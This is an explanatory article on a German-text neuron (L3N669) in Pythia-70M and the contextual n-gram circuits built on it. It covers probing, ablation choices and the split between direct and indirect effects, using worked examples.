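# The German-text neuron in Pythia-70M and the contextual n-gram circuits built on it

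## Pythia-70M, its neurons and the idea of a contextual n-gram

L3N669 (layer 3, neuron 669) is one of about 12,000 neurons in Pythia-70M, a small language model that the research group EleutherAI trained for scientific study. The neuron is active on German text and largely inactive on English. Because its activity matches a property that a person can name, it was a convenient test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute.

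Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found that removing L3N669 raises the fully trained model's prediction error on German by more than 10%. Part of this increase comes through later layers, which complete certain three-token German sequences well only when the neuron signals German. On a selected set of those sequences, removing the neuron more than doubles the error. Early in training, the model could already complete the sequences and the neuron could already tell German from English, but the completions did not yet depend on the neuron. That dependence grew slowly over the rest of training, while accuracy on the sequences barely improved. Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit, one built from parts that had already formed with their own functions. They do not know why it forms.

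### From tokens to a neuron's weights

A language model of this kind takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Most common English words are single tokens, while other words are split into several, sometimes for trivial reasons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Harvard", which is one token after a space but is split into "Har" and "vard" without one.

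The loss measures the model's error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and a uniform guess over a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 10.8. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. Because it is an average over tokens, a 10% rise can mean slightly worse predictions everywhere or very bad ones in a few places, and much of the later work on L3N669 is about distinguishing these two cases.

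Inside the model, each position in the text has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream. It starts as a vector that stands for the current token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something to it, and after the last layer an output matrix (the unembedding) turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A layer has two parts. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each position separately, and that is where the neurons are. Leaving attention out, Gurnee and colleagues write the feed-forward step in this form:

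$$h' = h + W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(h) + b_{fc}\big) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream before the step and $h'$ is the stream after it. First, $\gamma$ normalises $h$. The matrix $W_{fc}$ then computes a weighted sum of the normalised entries for each neuron, and $b_{fc}$ shifts each sum by a constant. The GELU nonlinearity, $\sigma$, leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The matrix $W_{\text{proj}}$ turns the results back into a vector the size of the stream, which the layer adds to the stream along with a constant, $b_{\text{proj}}$.

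For a single neuron $i$ this comes down to two steps:

$$a_i = \sigma\big(w_i^{\text{in}} \cdot \gamma(h) + b_i\big), \qquad \text{contribution to the stream} = a_i\, w_i^{\text{out}}$$

The reading weights $w_i^{\text{in}}$ determine which pattern in the stream activates the neuron, and the writing weights $w_i^{\text{out}}$ determine what it adds to the stream when it is active. In Pythia-70M each set has 512 numbers, so L3N669 has 1,025 learned numbers, including its bias. Its activation, $a_i$, is one number per token.

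Gurnee and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for this value after the nonlinearity. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no particular reason for a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. The hidden units can't be rotated in this way because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. This gives features of the text some reason to line up with individual neurons, though they may not.

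A neuron's only input is the vector at its own position, so any information it receives about the surrounding text must come through attention. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes one way this happens in GPT-2 Small, another small model. Some of its attention heads spread their attention broadly over earlier positions, in a pattern that depends only weakly on what the tokens are. The combined output of these heads is close to a linear summary of the recent text, and neurons in the first layer respond to it. One of those neurons distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. L3N669 may get its signal in a similar way, but this result comes from a different model.

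### The model and its training text

The figures below come from the model card, EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, except for the neuron count, which Gurnee and colleagues give.

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers | 6, numbered 0 to 5 |
| Width of the residual stream | 512 |
| Attention heads | 8 per layer |
| Feed-forward neurons | 12,288 (2,048 per layer) |
| Parameters | 70,426,624 |
| Parameters outside the token tables | 18,915,328 |
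| Training text | 299,892,736,000 tokens |
| Public checkpoints | 154 |

Nearly three quarters of Pythia-70M's parameters are in the two tables that convert tokens into vectors and back. The rest of the model has about 19 million parameters, and EleutherAI originally called the model 19M.

L3N669 is in the fourth of the model's six layers. It can affect the output scores directly, through its output weights, or indirectly, through layers 4 and 5, which together have 16 attention heads and 4,096 neurons. It doesn't receive the output of the attention heads in its own layer, because the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer run in parallel on the same input in all the Pythia models (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). The evidence that a text is German therefore has to reach L3N669 through attention in layers 0 to 2.

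Pythia-70M is small enough for researchers to test neurons one at a time and repeat the test at many points in training. Single neurons also matter more in it than in larger models. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed a French-detecting neuron at zero in the 70M model, the loss on French text rose by 8% on average. The same operation in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons raised the loss by 0.2%. The large effect makes the small model easier to study, but the size of a result found in it may not carry over to larger models.

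The checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved during training, matter at least as much. Biderman and colleagues built Pythia because public models lacked a usable record of their training. They trained 16 models on public data in a known order and saved checkpoints of each one from before training began until it ended. Researchers can load any checkpoint and run the same experiment on it, which is how Quirke and colleagues could tell when the neuron formed and when other parts of the model came to depend on it.

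Gurnee and colleagues worked with an early release of the suite, and EleutherAI later retrained every model. The listed changes for the 70M size are minor: a faster implementation of attention and some extra early checkpoints. But a neuron's number identifies a unit in one particular set of weights, so neuron 669 may not have the same function in the retrained model.

Pythia-70M was trained on the Pile, which Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Pile* as 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, including web pages, medical papers, court opinions and GitHub code. Using a language classifier, they roughly estimate that 97.4% of it is English. Most of the sources are English by design, but one is the proceedings of the European Parliament from 1996 to 2012 in 21 languages, which makes up 0.73% of the bytes. If that share were split evenly, each language would have about 0.035%. German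 probably has more, because the records in the languages of newer member states start later. There is also German in the web text, since Gao and colleagues did not filter other languages out of it.

Biderman and colleagues considered a multilingual corpus but decided against it, partly because they did not feel able to vet the quality of the existing ones. The model card describes Pythia as English-only and unsuitable for generating text in other languages. L3N669 detects a language that made up a very small share of the training text. Biderman and colleagues also used a tokenizer built from the Pile, by a method that gives frequent character sequences their own tokens, and German words tend to split into more tokens than English ones. For Pythia, much of predicting German is therefore finishing words that have already begun.

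Quirke and colleagues also took their German and English evaluation text from the parliamentary proceedings, in validation sets of 2,000 examples, so "German" in their results mostly means the formal German of parliamentary debate.

### Context neurons and neurons with several jobs

A context neuron is active on most tokens of one kind of text, whatever the individual tokens are, while other neurons detect particular tokens. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) measures this second kind of specialisation using n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. An n-gram triggers a neuron if the neuron is active at the last token of the sequence, and a neuron is more specialised if fewer n-grams account for at least 95% of its activations. In the largest models of that study, one to five tokens were enough for a substantial share of neurons. A context neuron is active on too many different tokens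 for such a short list. Gurnee and colleagues show one in a larger Pythia model that is active on the word "return" in Go code and inactive on the same word in other programming languages. A language neuron could similarly distinguish between uses of a token such as "Die", which is an article in German and a different word in English.

Interpretability researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one feature of the input and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia-70M is a good example of a polysemantic neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found that it activates on "factors" in "prime factors" and on "International Coven" (presumably the start of "Covenant"). They also found that 16 of its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens of training text were on the letters "he" inside German words that begin with "Schönhe".

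The standard explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons, so features share them and interfere with each other. When neuron 111 is active, later layers receive evidence for both "prime factors" and a German word, and they need other neurons to tell which is present. Sharing works well for n-grams because only one n-gram of a given length can end at a given token, so two of them never have to be present at once. German, however, is present together with every German word, and the evidence for it accumulates from many small hints, so Gurnee and colleagues expected contexts to have their own neurons. They found neurons that seemed to fit this expectation, but warned that proving a neuron monosemantic is extremely difficult. Their French neuron, for example, also responds to French names in text that is not French.

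Researchers again disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argued that most individual neurons are understandable after all. Heimersheim, another interpretability researcher, thought the essay made valuable contributions but was not convinced by its biggest claims.

### What makes an n-gram contextual

A trigram is an n-gram of three tokens, and the usual test is whether the model predicts the third from the first two. Gurnee and colleagues' example shows that "he" is a token inside German words like "Schönheit" ("beauty"). Suppose, for illustration, that the whole word splits into "Sch", "ön", "he" and "it". The last three tokens are then a trigram, and a model that has learned it will put a high probability on "it" after "ön" and "he".

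A completion is an ordinary n-gram if the model makes it in any kind of text, and a contextual n-gram if later layers make it only, or mainly, when a context neuron signals the right kind of text. One can tell the two apart by overwriting L3N669 with its typical value on English text and measuring the probability of the token "it". If that probability drops from 0.8 to 0.3, the loss on the token rises from 0.22 to 1.20, even though the input text is unchanged.

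It is not obvious why a model would work this way, since the tokens "ön" and "he" already point to German fairly strongly. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the reason is superposition: the neurons that recognise a German n-gram also activate partially on unrelated text, and requiring a German signal as well would keep those partial activations from adding noise. They make no claim about German n-grams in general, because they selected the ones for which the neuron matters most.

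### The two papers

In May 2023, Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models for neurons that track any of more than 100 features, using small classifiers that read one or a few neurons at a time. In one case study, they found context neurons for natural languages, programming languages and the sources that make up the Pile. In November of that year, Quirke and colleagues took up the German neuron in the smallest of these models and studied how later layers use its signal and when in training they begin to do so. Lucia Quirke and Lovis Heindrich led the project and ran the experiments. Neel Nanda was the main supervisor and Wes Gurnee the second, so the later paper is not an independent check on the earlier one.

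Quirke and colleagues presented *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* as a poster at Attributing Model Behavior at Scale, a NeurIPS workshop. In the workshop abstract, they used the term "hierarchical feature" for what they later called a second-order circuit. They also described the German neuron as forming gradually, whereas in the longer version most of its formation happens in a rapid early phase and only the dependence on it develops gradually.

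## Finding the German neuron by probing

To probe a model for information, a researcher records its activations on labelled text, then trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from them. If the probe works on new examples, the activations carry information about the labels. Sparse probing limits the probe to a few neurons, or in the simplest case to one. Quirke and colleagues used one-neuron probes to pick L3N669 out of the 12,288 neurons in Pythia-70M.

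### The one-neuron probe

For each neuron, they collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English. They used a random 16,000 of these 20,000 numbers to train the probe and kept the other 4,000 to test it. The probe is a logistic regression with a single input, the neuron's activation $a$:

$$P(\text{German} \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wa + b)}}$$

Training sets $w$ and $b$ so that the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The probability crosses one half at $a = -b/w$, so the probe amounts to a cut-off at that activation. If $w$ were 4 and $b$ were −2, the cut-off would be 0.5, and an activation of 1.2 would give a 94% probability of German.

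A probe with only two fitted numbers can barely memorise examples or do computation of its own, so a high score means that the neuron's own activity separates the two languages. A large classifier that reads a whole layer might work out the language from activations that merely record which tokens are present, in which case we would learn little about the model from its high score.

The score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Let $TP$ be the number of German examples that the probe labels German, $FP$ the number of English examples that it labels German, and $FN$ the number of German examples that it labels English. Then

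$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

L3N669 had the highest F1 of any neuron, peaking at 0.97 partway through training. For example, suppose the test set has 2,000 examples of each language, and the probe labels 1,920 of the German ones and 40 of the English ones as German. Precision is then 1,920/1,960, or 0.98, and recall is 1,920/2,000, or 0.96, which gives an F1 of 0.97.

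Different errors can produce the same F1 score. A probe would also get 0.97 if it missed 120 German examples and mislabelled no English ones, or if it caught all the German but mislabelled 120 English examples. Labelling everything German would still score 0.67 on this balanced test. Quirke and colleagues also checked their results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is about zero for guesswork and 0.94 in the worked example, and found much the same. Chance is unlikely to explain the score. With 4,000 test examples, the sampling error is well under one percentage point, so even the best of 12,288 uninformative neurons would score far below 0.97.

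### The search that found the French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues had already used sparse probing on a much larger scale, with probes that used from one to 256 neurons. Finding the best group of neurons is a hard combinatorial problem, but finding the best single neuron is easy. The simplest method ranks neurons by how much higher their average activation is with the feature than without it. Across all their models and features, the top-ranked neuron had an average F1 of 0.832 in the best layer, compared with 0.573 for a randomly chosen neuron. None of the more elaborate methods did better with one neuron.

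For the language probes, they took 28,084 passages of up to 512 tokens from the European Parliament proceedings in nine languages: Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Swedish. They trained each probe to separate one language from the other eight. They cut each passage from a random place in its document, partly to avoid opening lines that might reveal the speaker's country. Then they averaged each neuron's activation over the passage, so the probe received one number per neuron for each passage.

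Averaging works without knowing beforehand which tokens a neuron responds to. But a neuron that was active only on French nouns would also have a higher average in French. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recorded the activations of the neurons they had found on every token. For each token in the vocabulary, they compared the activations inside and outside the target language. Their French neuron was active on French tokens in general, not only on nouns, and mostly inactive elsewhere.

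The German study's probe classified individual token activations, so its score of 0.97 is more informative than the same score on passage averages. If a neuron were active only on German nouns, a probe on it could not reach high recall without also labelling most English tokens as German.

### Which Pythia-70M has the neuron

A neuron's number is valid for only one of the two releases of Pythia-70M, so it matters which one L3N669 belongs to. Gurnee's lists of interpretable neurons, published on GitHub in *wesg52/sparse-probing*, are for the early release. Quirke and colleagues do not state which release they used, but judging by their checkpoint numbers, it was probably the retrained one.

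For the retrained model, EleutherAI saved the initial weights, ten more checkpoints up to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. Counting from zero, checkpoint 10 is step 512. The early release had only the checkpoints at every 1,000 steps, so its tenth would fall at about step 10,000, or 7% of the way through training. Quirke and colleagues found that the model acquired most of its general ability around checkpoint 10, at the same time as the learning-rate warm-up, when the size of the weight updates rises from near zero at the start of training. That timing fits step 512, but step 10,000 is far too late.

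L3N669 is therefore most likely a neuron in the retrained weights. Any German neuron in the early release probably has a different number, because tiny numerical differences can compound over 143,000 training steps. It is safest to repeat the search on the weights being used. Gurnee, posting as wesg52, provides a short script in *llm-context-neurons* that does this for any Pythia model and lists the ten most predictive neurons for each language.

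### Is it really a German neuron?

The probe for L3N669 contrasted German only with English. Many kinds of neuron would pass that test, including one active on every language except English. The nine-language test is much stricter. The table gives the F1 scores that several kinds of ideal neuron would get on the two tests, assuming equal amounts of text in each language.

| The neuron is active on | German against English | German against eight other languages |
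|---|---|---|
| German only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German and Dutch | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| German, Dutch and Swedish | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Everything except English | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Gurnee and colleagues show several language neurons from the early Pythia-70M that did well on the stricter test, so a model of this size can apparently separate one language from its neighbours with a single neuron. This is encouraging for L3N669 but not conclusive, because L3N669 is probably from a different set of weights. Dutch is the obvious language to try, because it shares frequent tokens with German, such as "die", and the training data contained Dutch parliamentary text. Danish and Afrikaans, neither of which was among the nine languages, would also be worth trying. It would take little work to replace the English examples with Dutch ones, keep the German ones, and see whether the old cut-off still works.

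Gurnee and colleagues warn that their passages are all similar in style and topic, so a probe might pick up on those instead of language. For the contrast between German and English, the similarity helps. Both sets of text come from the same parliament, so a neuron that tracked politics or formal speech would be about equally active in both, and the probe would fail to separate them. But this test can't distinguish a neuron for formal German from a neuron for all German, because both would get the same score. Chat messages, recipes and dialect writing would distinguish them, and L3N669 could turn out to be weaker on all three.

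Names probably also activate L3N669 in some text that isn't German. If it resembles the French neuron, which also responds to names and other strongly French tokens in foreign text, an English article about Angela Merkel would activate it in places. Whether this counts as an error depends on what one means by German. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about their neurons for programming languages. Many of these stop activating inside code comments, which are part of a Python file, for example, but usually aren't written in Python.

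The hardest possibility to exclude is that the neuron also responds to something rare and unrelated, because a random sample will contain few examples of it, or none. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that had an F1 above 0.95 as a detector of the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations over the full text. The rest were section headings, and the probe had missed this because its negative examples were random tokens, hardly any of which came from headings.

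A balanced test overstates precision for the same reason, even if the neuron has no other function. In the worked example, the probe mislabels 2% of English tokens. If one token in a thousand in the training text is German, a million tokens would include 1,000 German ones. The probe would catch 960 of these and mislabel nearly 20,000 other tokens, so fewer than one in twenty of the tokens above the cut-off would be German. The true figure could be much better or worse, since errors on parliamentary English may not be typical and the strongest activations may be almost all German. But a neuron could score 0.97 on balanced data even if most of the tokens that activate it are not German.

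The best remedy that Gurnee and colleagues offer is laborious: reading the examples that activate the neuron most strongly in text where German should be rare, such as code or medical abstracts. Precision and recall can guide the search. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron represents a broader feature than the label, or several features. High precision with low recall suggests a narrower feature. The neuron they found in Pythia-6.9B by probing for verbs fit this second pattern, and on inspection it was active on most verbs but not on passive ones.

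Probing doesn't show that the model uses the neuron. A probe finds a correlation between activations and labels, and a neuron can carry information that no later layer depends on. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that predicted a person's gender, occupation or whether the person was alive, but removing such neurons one at a time barely affected the model's ability to classify people by these properties. The model might have computed the facts earlier, or stored them in several places. Many neurons in Pythia-70M also seem to detect German, since 229 of them reached an F1 of 0.85 or more at some point in training. L3N669 stands out for how much removing it worsens the model's predictions, and measuring that requires intervening on the neuron.

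### How a neuron could detect the surrounding language

Quirke and colleagues did not determine how L3N669 gets its signal. The current token is often enough to suggest that the text is German, as with "und", but a token like "die" needs context, which attention has to bring in from earlier positions.

The evidence for a language comes from many small hints, so the total can fall anywhere between clearly French and clearly not French. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a neuron's nonlinearity could turn this total into a more binary signal.

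Alex Gibson gives a much more detailed account for GPT-2 Small in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*. It begins with the formula for attention. Up to a small approximation, the share of its attention that a first-layer head gives to the token $x_i$ at position $i$ is

$$\text{attention}_i \approx \frac{p_i\, c(x_i)}{\sum_j p_j\, c(x_j)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the head's preference for that position, $c(x_i)$ is its preference for that token, and the denominator sums over all positions so far. The $p_i$ add up to one. Both preferences also depend on the current token, which Gibson holds fixed.

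The denominator is awkward because it makes each token's influence depend on all the others. Gibson observed that for some heads it hardly changes. If $p$ is spread over hundreds of positions, the denominator is an average over hundreds of tokens, so it is stable. With equal weights on 500 independent tokens, its standard deviation is about 1/22 that of a single token's $c$. One can then measure the denominator on one ordinary "calibration text" and treat it as a constant.

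Once the denominator is a constant, each token makes its own separate contribution. Gibson combined six such heads and followed their output into the first-layer neurons. For neuron $k$, their joint contribution to the input is approximately

$$\sum_i p_i\, s_k(x_i)$$

where $s_k(x_i)$ is a fixed score for the token. The scores come from the model's weights and the calibration constants, so one can list the tokens that push a neuron up or down without running the model on a large collection of text.

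This is close to how naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, would identify a language. The classifier scores each token by how much more common it is in German than in English, then adds up the scores, ignoring word order. A stray "und" in an English paragraph barely changes the total, while a German paragraph contains dozens of tokens that raise it. The neuron instead receives an average of the scores, because the position weights add up to one, so a longer text makes its input steadier but not larger.

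Gibson found more than 100 neurons with large token scores, and most had a recognisable theme. The neuron for Commonwealth English is among the clearest. The tokens that push it up most include "favour", "behaviour", "programme", "London", "BBC" and "Labour", and those that push it down include "favor", "color", "center", "Texas" and "GOP". It was inactive on the calibration text, so Gibson discovered it from the weights. (The paper numbers it 704 in one place and 300 in another.)

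These lists mix spellings, places and institutions. A neuron that adds up token scores does not represent language separately, so anything much more common in British text increases its activation. An American article about Manchester would activate this neuron a little. If language neurons in Pythia work the same way, we would expect the French one to respond to French names and L3N669 to be at least somewhat active on Dutch.

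Gibson compared the approximation with the real contributions of the six heads on 1,000 web texts and found a median correlation of 0.95 across neurons. The approximation was less accurate on text with an unusual share of very common words, such as the Bible, where it consistently underestimated the input to a neuron for religious writing. The comparison covers only what these heads contribute to a neuron's input. The neuron's final activation also depends on the current token and the other heads.

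Applying this to L3N669 is an inference, and the two models differ in relevant ways. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the token vector, which lets Gibson separate $p$ from $c$. Pythia rotates part of each head's internal vectors by an angle that depends on position, so a head could give one token more weight than another at some positions and less at others. Gibson's preliminary look at Pythia could not rule this out. L3N669 also sits deeper in its model. GPT-2's first-layer neurons receive the current token and the output of the attention heads in their own layer. L3N669 receives the output of three layers, including neurons that may already have detected pieces of German words.

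One detail of the German study fits Gibson's account. To check their trigrams, Quirke and colleagues placed them after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent in German, so the prompts had German vocabulary but no German grammar. If the completions depend on L3N669 in these prompts too, a mix of common German tokens must be enough to activate it. Shuffling the tokens before a given position in ordinary German text and measuring the neuron again would test this more directly. If the neuron relies on a weighted average of token scores, its activation should hardly change.

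## Measuring the neuron's effect by ablation

To ablate a neuron, a researcher overwrites its activation while the model runs and measures how much worse the predictions become. The weights and the input text stay the same.

Quirke and colleagues ran the model on German text while holding L3N669 at its average activation on English text. This is a form of mean ablation. If $a_t$ is the neuron's normal activation at token $t$ and $\bar{a}_{\text{EN}}$ is its English average, the residual stream at that token changes by

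$$(\bar{a}_{\text{EN}} - a_t)\, w^{\text{out}}$$

Layers 4 and 5 then run as usual on the altered stream. In the fully trained model, the ablation raises the average loss on German text by more than 10%.

They repeated the test, one neuron at a time, on the other 228 neurons that had reached an F1 of 0.85 at some point in training. Most of these had no noticeable effect on the loss for either language. Many had stopped detecting German by the end of training, but removing them barely changed the loss even at the checkpoints where they were accurate.

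The other detectors may still matter as a group. Suppose ten neurons each add the same German signal to the residual stream, and later layers respond to the sum. Removing any one of them leaves 90% of the signal, so each looks unimportant. Ablating all 228 at once would show whether they matter together, but the published results are for single neurons.

### What a 10% rise means for individual tokens

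Because the loss is a negative logarithm, adding $d$ to the loss on a token divides its probability by $e^d$. If the model's average loss on German were 3.0, for example, a 10% rise would add an average of 0.3 per token. The table shows three ways of reaching that average, and how each would change the probability of a token that the model had given 0.5.

| Share of tokens affected | Extra loss on each | Probability falls from 0.5 to |
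|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| One in five | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| One in twenty | 6.0 | 0.001 |

The loss increase must be uneven, since the loss more than doubles on the selected trigrams. But those trigrams were chosen for their sensitivity, so they don't show how much of the 10% increase comes from sequences like them and how much from small changes elsewhere. A histogram of the loss increase over all German tokens would show this.

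The percentage increase in loss also depends on the model's loss before ablation. An increase of 0.3 is 10% for a model with a loss of 3.0 but 15% for a model with a loss of 2.0.

### Choosing the replacement value

The simplest alternative to mean ablation is zero ablation, which sets the activation to 0. To compare the two, we can split the neuron's activation on a German token into its average on German text and the deviation from that average, $a_t = \bar{a}_{\text{DE}} + \delta_t$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses the same split for attention heads.

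| Replacement value | What the ablation removes |
|---|---|
| Zero | $\bar{a}_{\text{DE}} + \delta_t$ |
| German average | $\delta_t$ |
| English average | $(\bar{a}_{\text{DE}} - \bar{a}_{\text{EN}}) + \delta_t$ |

A context neuron's average activation carries most of its signal. If L3N669 had an average of 2.0 on German and 0.1 on English, and we replaced its activation with the German average, later layers would still receive the signal for German. The loss might hardly change, even if those layers depended heavily on the neuron. Using the English average instead removes the difference between the two languages, which is what matters here. *Thinking Sparks!* ablated heads in reasoning models and found that mean ablation often only weakly separated important groups of heads from unimportant ones.

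L3N669's average activation on English text is probably close to zero, because the neuron is largely inactive on English and GELU never outputs less than about −0.17. Names and foreign words could raise the average.

Quirke and colleagues preferred an average to zero because it keeps any constant output that other components rely on. A neuron that is always at 1.5 acts as a bias term, so setting it to zero would cause damage even though the neuron carries no information about the input. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) gives the related reason that an average is less likely than zero to produce activations that never occur in normal operation.

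These unusual activations can account for much of an ablation's measured effect. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) distinguish the damage from losing a neuron's information from the noise added by pushing the model into states it doesn't normally enter. They ablated a random half of the attention units in Mistral 7B, which had a loss of 1.89 beforehand. The loss rose to 2.35 when they replaced each unit's activation with its most common value, 2.43 with its average, 2.49 with zero, and between 4.5 and 5.9 with activations copied from random or generated text. They did not test feed-forward neurons, and removing half of the units is far more drastic than removing one.

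The English average is an ordinary value for L3N669 but is unusual in German text. Layers 4 and 5 receive a signal from L3N669 that is typical of English, along with German tokens and probably German signals from other neurons. This combination was rare in training. The 10% therefore measures the harm from giving the later layers a wrong signal, which may be greater than the harm from giving them no signal. There may be no activation that means "no signal", since a low value is itself evidence that the text isn't German.

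Optimal ablation instead replaces the neuron's activation with the constant that gives the lowest loss. On German text alone, that constant would probably be near the German average, and the measured effect could be tiny. On an equal mixture of German and English, it would lie between the two averages. Neither optimal ablation nor using the English average is more correct in general. Using the English average tests what happens when the model processes German without this neuron's usual German signal.

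Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the components that five language models used for six tasks, then compared zero ablation with mean ablation. The drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and 0.86 or 0.80 for sets of individual neurons, depending on how they selected the neurons. Their main conclusions held under both methods, although in some models the estimated importance of a set changed by about a quarter.

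Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found the same pattern with zero and mean ablation. Their units are coordinates of the residual stream, not feed-forward neurons. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they zeroed the 1% of units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Across seven models, this lowered accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units. Mean ablation of the selected units also lowered accuracy more than mean ablation of random units.

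In *TinySQL* (2025), a study of models that write database queries, zero and mean ablation instead led to different circuits. The circuits found with zero ablation recovered the model's performance much better than random circuits did, while those found with mean ablation were smaller and did about as well as random ones. The L3N669 ablation tests one neuron that a probe had already picked out, so it involves no search of this kind.

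Mistakes in the code can matter more than any of these choices. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural but incorrect way to switch off one attention head, which is to zero part of the layer's output after a matrix has mixed all the heads together. On a copying task, the flawed and corrected methods had no heads in common in their top five, and the correlation between their measured effects was 0.057. The equivalent mistake for L3N669 would be to overwrite coordinate 669 of the layer's output instead of hidden unit 669. This would stop the program with an error because the output has only 512 coordinates.

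### Is the damage confined to German?

Before calling L3N669 selective for German, we would want to know that removing it leaves English predictions intact, but Quirke and colleagues report no English figure for this neuron. They do state that most of the 229 detectors have no noticeable effect on either language, but L3N669 is the neuron that stands out from the rest, so we can't infer from this that removing it leaves English unaffected.

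Ablating the neuron probably has little effect on English text, because it replaces activations that are already low with their own average. A harder test would be to hold the neuron at its German average while the model processes English text. If the loss rose and the model began to favor German words, that would show that later layers respond to the neuron's signal even when the surrounding tokens are English.

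The best available evidence on selectivity comes from the French neuron in a model of the same size. When Gurnee and colleagues set it to zero, loss rose by 8% on French and barely changed in other contexts. The French increase is close to the German result, but the two studies used different replacement values and probably different releases of Pythia-70M.

Recent studies often include fuller controls. For example, *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) measures how removing a language's neurons affects that language and other languages, and compares this with removing random neurons. Such comparisons are needed because Li and Subramani found that removing the heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered for one task often hurt unrelated tasks about as much. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific. With zero ablation, removing a task's own set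 lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's set did. This makes it more plausible that L3N669 is selective, but it would still be worth measuring how ablating it affects the loss on English text.

The effect of a single language neuron shrinks quickly as models grow. The 0.2% rise in Pythia-6.9B is one fortieth of the 8% rise in Pythia-70M, and the larger model has about 43 times as many neurons. These ratios are similar, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

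Differences in baseline loss can't explain a gap of this size. If the small model's loss on French were 3.0 and the large one's were 2.0, the increases would be 0.24 and 0.004, which are even further apart. More likely, the larger model spreads its language signal over more neurons. Gurnee and colleagues note that larger models can divide a broad feature among several narrower neurons, and they also have room for more duplicates. In either case, later layers could depend on the language signal as much as they do in Pythia-70M but very little on any one neuron.

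### Separating direct from indirect effects

Quirke and colleagues separated the neuron's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through layers 4 and 5, using a method from McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*. It uses four runs on the same German text:

1. Run the model normally. Save the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of layers 4 and 5, and record the loss, $L_{\text{normal}}$.
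2. Hold L3N669 at its English average and let layers 4 and 5 respond. Save their outputs and record the loss, $L_{\text{ablated}}$.
3. Hold L3N669 at its English average again, but overwrite the outputs of layers 4 and 5 with those saved in step 1. The loss is $L_{\text{direct}}$.
4. Leave L3N669 alone, but overwrite the outputs of layers 4 and 5 with those saved in step 2. The loss is $L_{\text{indirect}}$.

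Subtracting $L_{\text{normal}}$ from the other three losses gives the total, direct and indirect effects. In step 3, the later layers produce the same outputs as they would without the ablation, so any increase in loss must come from removing the neuron's own contribution. In step 4, that contribution is present, but the later layers produce the outputs they would if it were missing.

The neuron's direct effect on a prediction comes only from its activation at the current token, because information can't move between positions without an attention head. The indirect effect can also come from its activations at earlier tokens, which the attention heads in layers 4 and 5 can carry forward.

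In an invented example, the input ends in "Schönhe" and the next token is either the correct "it" or a single rival. The lead of "it" is its score minus the rival's score. L3N669 directly adds 1 to the lead, and the later layers add 3, but only when the neuron signals German. The rest of the model contributes −1. With two options, a lead of $m$ gives "it" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

| Run | Lead of "it" | Probability | Loss |
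|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1 + 1 + 3 = 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Ablated | −1 + 0 + 0 = −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Direct | −1 + 0 + 3 = 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Indirect | −1 + 1 + 0 = 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The direct effect is 0.08 and the indirect effect is 0.64, which add up to 0.72, but the total effect is 1.26. The changes in the lead do add up (1 + 3 = 4), but the changes in the loss don't, because the loss is a curved function of the lead. A small drop in the lead barely raises the loss when the model is confident, but a drop of the same size raises it much more once the lead has already shrunk.

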